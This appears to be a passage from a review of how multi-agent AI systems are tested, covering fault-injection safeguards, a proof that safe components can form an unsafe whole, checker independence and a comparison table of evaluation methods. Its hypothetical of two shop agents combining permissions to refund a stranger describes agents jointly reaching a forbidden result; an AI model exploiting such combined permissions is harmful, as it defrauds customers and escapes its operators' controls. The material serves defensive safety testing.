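Paul and Nandy's explanation of at least one incident is doubtful. They report that a threshold of 0.85 changed very slightly when passed from a Python program to a TypeScript program and back, causing the system to drop 23% of its results. But both languages normally store such numbers in the same 64-bit format and exchange them without loss. Unusual conversion code could have caused the problem, but the paper mentions none. The incident counts may therefore be less certain than the close agreement between the two people who sorted the incidents suggests.

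To test possible safeguards, Paul and Nandy built a system with six components and injected 23 faults, one for each kind of failure. They ran every fault 100 times with each safeguard and 100 times without it. One safeguard was a *circuit breaker*, which stops using a component after five failures in 30 seconds and passes on a fallback answer. With it, a failure reached an average of 0.4 components instead of 3.8. Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. One check required the retrieved documents to have an average similarity to the question of at least 0.62. In the nine-day incident the similarity had fallen from 0.78 to 0.41, so such a check would probably have caught the problem on the first day.

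This experiment shows that the safeguards can stop the faults they were designed for. It can't show whether the list of 23 kinds of failure is complete, because the injected faults came from the same list. With three or more safeguards, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for a system that had only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they should also have compared it with ordinary automatic retries, which many teams already use.

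### How safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Testing parts separately can't guarantee a safe system, even when there are only two parts. Suppose one of the shop's agents can change the bank account on a customer's record, and another can pay refunds to the account on record. Alone, the first agent can't pay out money, and the second can only pay the customer's own account. Together, they can send a refund to a stranger if the first agent puts the stranger's account on the record before the second pays.

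Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this in general terms. Let u₁ and u₂ be two capabilities and f a forbidden result, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. A set of capabilities is safe if it can't lead to f. Then

- {u₁} is safe, because u₂ is missing,
- {u₂} is safe, because u₁ is missing,
- {u₁, u₂} is unsafe, because the rule applies.

Given this proof, nobody can conclude that a system is safe just because each part is safe, however carefully they tested the parts.

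The proof doesn't show how often this happens, because one example is enough to refute a general rule. It also shows only what agents could do, not how likely they are to do it. Spera concedes that the idea isn't new, since security specialists have long known that harmless permissions can be dangerous in combination.

The paper reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks with several tools included a step that required two or more earlier results at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, as in Spera's example of a travel agent that needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The figure therefore shows that joint requirements are common, not that 42.6% of systems are unsafe.

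Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, also describes a way to check whether a combination of agents is safe. A program starts with the agents' capabilities, adds everything the rules make possible, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the forbidden result is on the final list, the combination is unsafe. The check is quick even for large systems, but it needs a complete list of rules, so it can't reveal the ones nobody has thought of, which are what a tester would like to find. The shop can still use a simple version by reviewing the combined permissions of all its agents whenever it adds one.

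### The refund system with a less independent checker

The refund example shows how a system's error rate can change while every component test stays the same. In the original calculation, 14.5% of decisions were wrong and the checker caught 80% of them, so 2.9% of all requests ended in an undetected error. Suppose the shop measured the 80% by giving the checker a standard set of planted errors. If the checker runs on the same model as the decision agent and shares its misreadings, it might catch only 50% of the errors that the decision agent really makes. The share of undetected errors is then

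0.145 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.0725, or 7.3%.

Out of 1,000 requests, about 73 wrong decisions now reach customers instead of 29. The lookup agent is still right in 95% of its test cases, the decision agent in 90%, and the checker still catches 80% of the planted errors.

Improving a component can even make the system worse. Suppose the shop starts with a checker that is independent of the decision agent, and then replaces the agent with a better one that is right in 95% of cases. The share of wrong decisions before checking falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. But if the new agent runs on the same model as the checker, and the checker catches only half of its errors, 4.9% of requests end in an undetected error, and the shop makes two thirds more wrong refunds than it did with the old agent.

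A test of the whole system with 300 varied cases would probably reveal the increase in undetected errors from 2.9% to 7.3%. The shop should expect about 22 such errors instead of 9, and 22 errors in 300 cases give a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 11%.

The shop could not tell from this result which part to repair, because harder cases or a worse lookup agent could have had the same effect. To find out, it can test the checker alone, using Ghanem's comparison of the decision agent's own errors with planted ones. The ratio is 50% to 20%, or 2.5. The component test is useful, but the shop needed the system's own errors to know what to test.

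### The methods side by side

The costs in this table are based on the assumption that each run of the system costs about the same. Judging the results can cost more than producing them, especially when employees have to do it.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Oracle needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model evaluation | How does this model compare with others under the same conditions? | Low, and one result serves many developers | Usually an existing answer key or automatic check | What the other parts add, block or damage |
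| Undisturbed test of the whole system | How often is the final result right under normal conditions? | Moderate, and due again after every change to a part | A check of the final result for every case | Which part caused a failure, and faults that did not occur |
| Stress test | What happens when a particular thing goes wrong? | Moderate for a short list of faults, high for a search through combinations | A check of the final result, plus undisturbed runs for comparison | How often the fault occurs in use |
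| Repeated runs | How much does the result depend on chance? | One full run per repetition | None for measuring variation, one for measuring success | Mistakes that the system makes every time |
| Different versions | Where do the versions disagree? | One full run per version, plus building the versions | None for finding disagreements, one for settling them | Mistakes that all versions share |
| Shadow operation | How would a new system decide real cases? | A second system for weeks, plus people to judge its decisions | Someone to judge the disagreements and a sample of the agreements | How people react to the new decisions |
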